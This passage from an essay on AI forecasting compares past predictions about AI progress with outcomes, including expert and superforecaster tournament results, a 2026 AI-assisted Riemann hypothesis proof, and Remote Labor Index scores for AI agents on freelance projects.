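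LeCun's stated reason concerned the training data, not opacity. It was doubtful, because people often write about cups on trays and cargo on ships, and a network that finds a general pattern in such passages doesn't need one about tables. Opacity did make the mistake easier to make, because LeCun had to guess what a model could learn from text about moving objects. Answering the question is still a much smaller achievement than controlling a robot, which is the ability he now emphasises.

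Two months later, Marcus published an essay in Nautilus called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He argued that the regular gains from larger models were an observed pattern that might not continue, rather than a law of nature, and that the measures used did not capture real comprehension. He recommended combining networks with systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He also mentioned that networks are black boxes, but he took this to mean that they would be hard to correct and work with, not that they would stop improving.

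ChatGPT appeared eight months after the essay, and models have improved enormously since. Marcus has replied that he never predicted an end to progress, and that the faults he described, such as invented facts and unreliable reasoning, were still there years later. He can also point out that many later systems use symbolic tools, as Claude used Lean. This is a fair defence of the essay's contents, but its prediction is hard to score because it had neither a date nor a measure.

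Marcus made a forecast that is much easier to test the same year, when he challenged Elon Musk to bet on what AI would be able to do in 2029. He said that it would not be able to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new model did this for the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Converting one proof does not show that AI can convert arbitrary ones, but this proof is among the hardest in the literature, and there are still three years until 2029. Another of his predictions, that no AI would be a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, looks much more likely to hold.

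### "Maybe 2050"

In October 2026, five weeks before Alpöge released his proof, Tao expected the Riemann hypothesis to take much longer. Mowshowitz reproduces a list of failed predictions, which gives Tao's view as that a proof needs "something beyond current AI… maybe 2050". A column in The New Indian Express reports a firmer prediction, that a proof should not be expected before 2050, and then only from people working with a new kind of AI and a new kind of mathematics. Both accounts are second-hand.

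Tao's date was wrong by about 24 years on either reading, but his reason may have been half right. Alpöge and Claude did use new mathematics, including the very long chain of theta lifts, so Tao's mistake may have been to assume that the AI of 2026 could not help create it.

His doubts came from the difficulty of the problem and the way models fail. The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math* reports an earlier interview in which he said that AI-written proofs look perfect but contain subtle errors that turn out to be really stupid. He thought models lacked a "sense of smell" that would warn them of a wrong turn. But he credited AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, with a sense of smell for chess and Go positions, even though it could not explain its judgements. So he did not think a machine had to be able to explain its intuitions to have them.

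Tao was not generally sceptical about AI in mathematics. He expected AI to settle thousands of conjectures within a few years, a few of them "quite high-profile", according to Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*. In *Terence Tao*, a March 2026 interview, Patel headed one part with the view that partnerships of humans and AI would dominate mathematics "for a lot longer". The Riemann proof came from such a partnership.

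Daniel Litt had given a fuller list of obstacles in July 2025, in a post that Willison (2025) quotes. He asked whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not." He noted that contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He thought AI would struggle with long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data, but he did not list opacity. He said some or all of these problems might be solved soon, and 16 months later Claude had overcome them well enough to help prove the theorem.

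The proof surprised many others. According to Mowshowitz, forecasters on the website Metaculus were still expecting it in the 2040s in July 2026, and around 2035 just before it appeared. When someone asked Claude itself about the chance of a proof within a 40-day period, its estimate was 0.05%.

### Predictions that were too optimistic

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Eight years earlier he had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967, which was 30 years too soon. Opacity can't explain these errors. Simon had helped write some of the leading programs of the time and believed that they showed how people think. He could read every line of them and understood them thoroughly, but he still overestimated how far their methods would go.

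In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, because a network could be trained on far more scans than any doctor could see. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. That year Hinton said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only reading images. Networks had become very good at reading images for many conditions, but radiologists also do procedures, talk to other doctors and deal with scans unlike those in the training data.

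Carmakers made the same kind of mistake. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels in commercial service by 2021. In April 2019 Musk promised "over a million robotaxis on the road" within about a year. Neither happened on time, although companies now carry passengers without a driver in some cities.

Early success at driving misled optimists because they assumed that the last part of the problem would be about as hard as the rest. In 1995 Pomerleau and a colleague, Todd Jochem, crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for about 98% of the way. They had to steer for only about 50 miles, but engineers spent the next 30 years working on the kind of rare situations that had required them to take over. Dreyfus's tree analogy does not fit this history well, because driverless cars kept improving.

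### Forecasts collected in advance

Famous failed predictions are a biased sample, because people compile lists of them after the event and have little reason to include a sceptic who turned out to be right. Successful predictions can mislead just as badly. Mowshowitz quotes a story posted in July 2026 by a user called Myk, in which the Riemann hypothesis falls on 21 November, the day the Lean organisations certified the proof. In the same story, Gödel's theorem falls the following February.

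It is better to use forecasts that someone collected before the outcome was known, from people who all answered the same questions. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered 169 participants, some of them experts in fields such as AI and others "superforecasters", who had excellent records at predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares their answers with what happened on the 38 questions, out of 172, that have been settled. The AI questions included three tests of language models and the date at which AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened:

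| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a probability for all of them together of

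0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

or about one in 32,000. They were not independent, because faster progress in AI would make all four more likely. The table is therefore closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones, but it was a surprise in one direction and larger for the superforecasters than for the experts.

The institute's account gives probabilities but not reasons, so it can't show whether opacity made anyone more cautious. However, the same forecasters were much too optimistic about two technologies whose basic chemistry is well understood. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. Knowing how a process works was evidently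 not enough to predict how quickly it would become cheap or common. These are too few technologies to show that poorly understood ones generally do better.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate, but it did not beat the trend rule either. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow changes.

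Forecasts can improve as an event approaches. Shortly before AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* had a median date of November 2025. Only 15 people had answered, and the question covered only publicly available models. The Riemann forecasts show that predictions made close to an event can still be wrong.

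The tournament's longer-range questions are still unresolved. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The experts' better record on the AI questions is not a strong reason to prefer their answer, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks.

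### How much freelance work AI can do

The Remote Labor Index offers a way to test a forecast about "any work a man can do", but only for work that people do on a computer. It consists of 240 real freelance projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder. The projects include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare an AI agent's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

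When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects. The other 141 or so fell short of the professional's work. In one project, a client wanted a model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's version looked much better than earlier models' attempts, but on close inspection the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded.

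Some of the gain came from better tools around the models. For the mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised the work before delivery. It also tried an AI judge, which scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human judges. The AI judge had trouble operating the software needed to inspect the work properly.

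The results count somewhat against the idea that small errors must ruin long tasks. Agents did no worse on projects that had taken a human professional longer, and if anything did slightly better. But the time a person takes is only a rough guide to how many steps an AI needs, and long and short projects involve different kinds of work. For example, the agents couldn't transcribe music, which a professional did quickly, but they finished coding work in minutes that took people hours.

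In *Math 2.0*, a set of lecture slides from October, Tao (2026) offers an explanation for such unevenness that doesn't depend on opacity. He says mathematics suits AI because computers can check proofs, the work needs no physical experiments, and good data are plentiful. He describes AI as astounding in some directions and inadequate in others, especially where success is subjective or data are scarce. He also points out that most problems at the frontier of mathematics remain unsolved even with massive computing power. This is still true after the Riemann proof.

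Agents' success rate on freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, about a 27-fold increase in the odds of success. If the odds rose 27-fold again, the rate would reach about 95% by the end of 2027. Continuing the trend in this way did well as a forecasting rule in the tournament, but Hinton and the carmakers were also extrapolating when they made their mistaken forecasts, and the remaining projects may be like the last 50 miles of Pomerleau's drive. But a forecaster who saw only the six successes of October 2025 and concluded that agents lacked something essential for professional work would have had to explain 93 more successes little over a year later.
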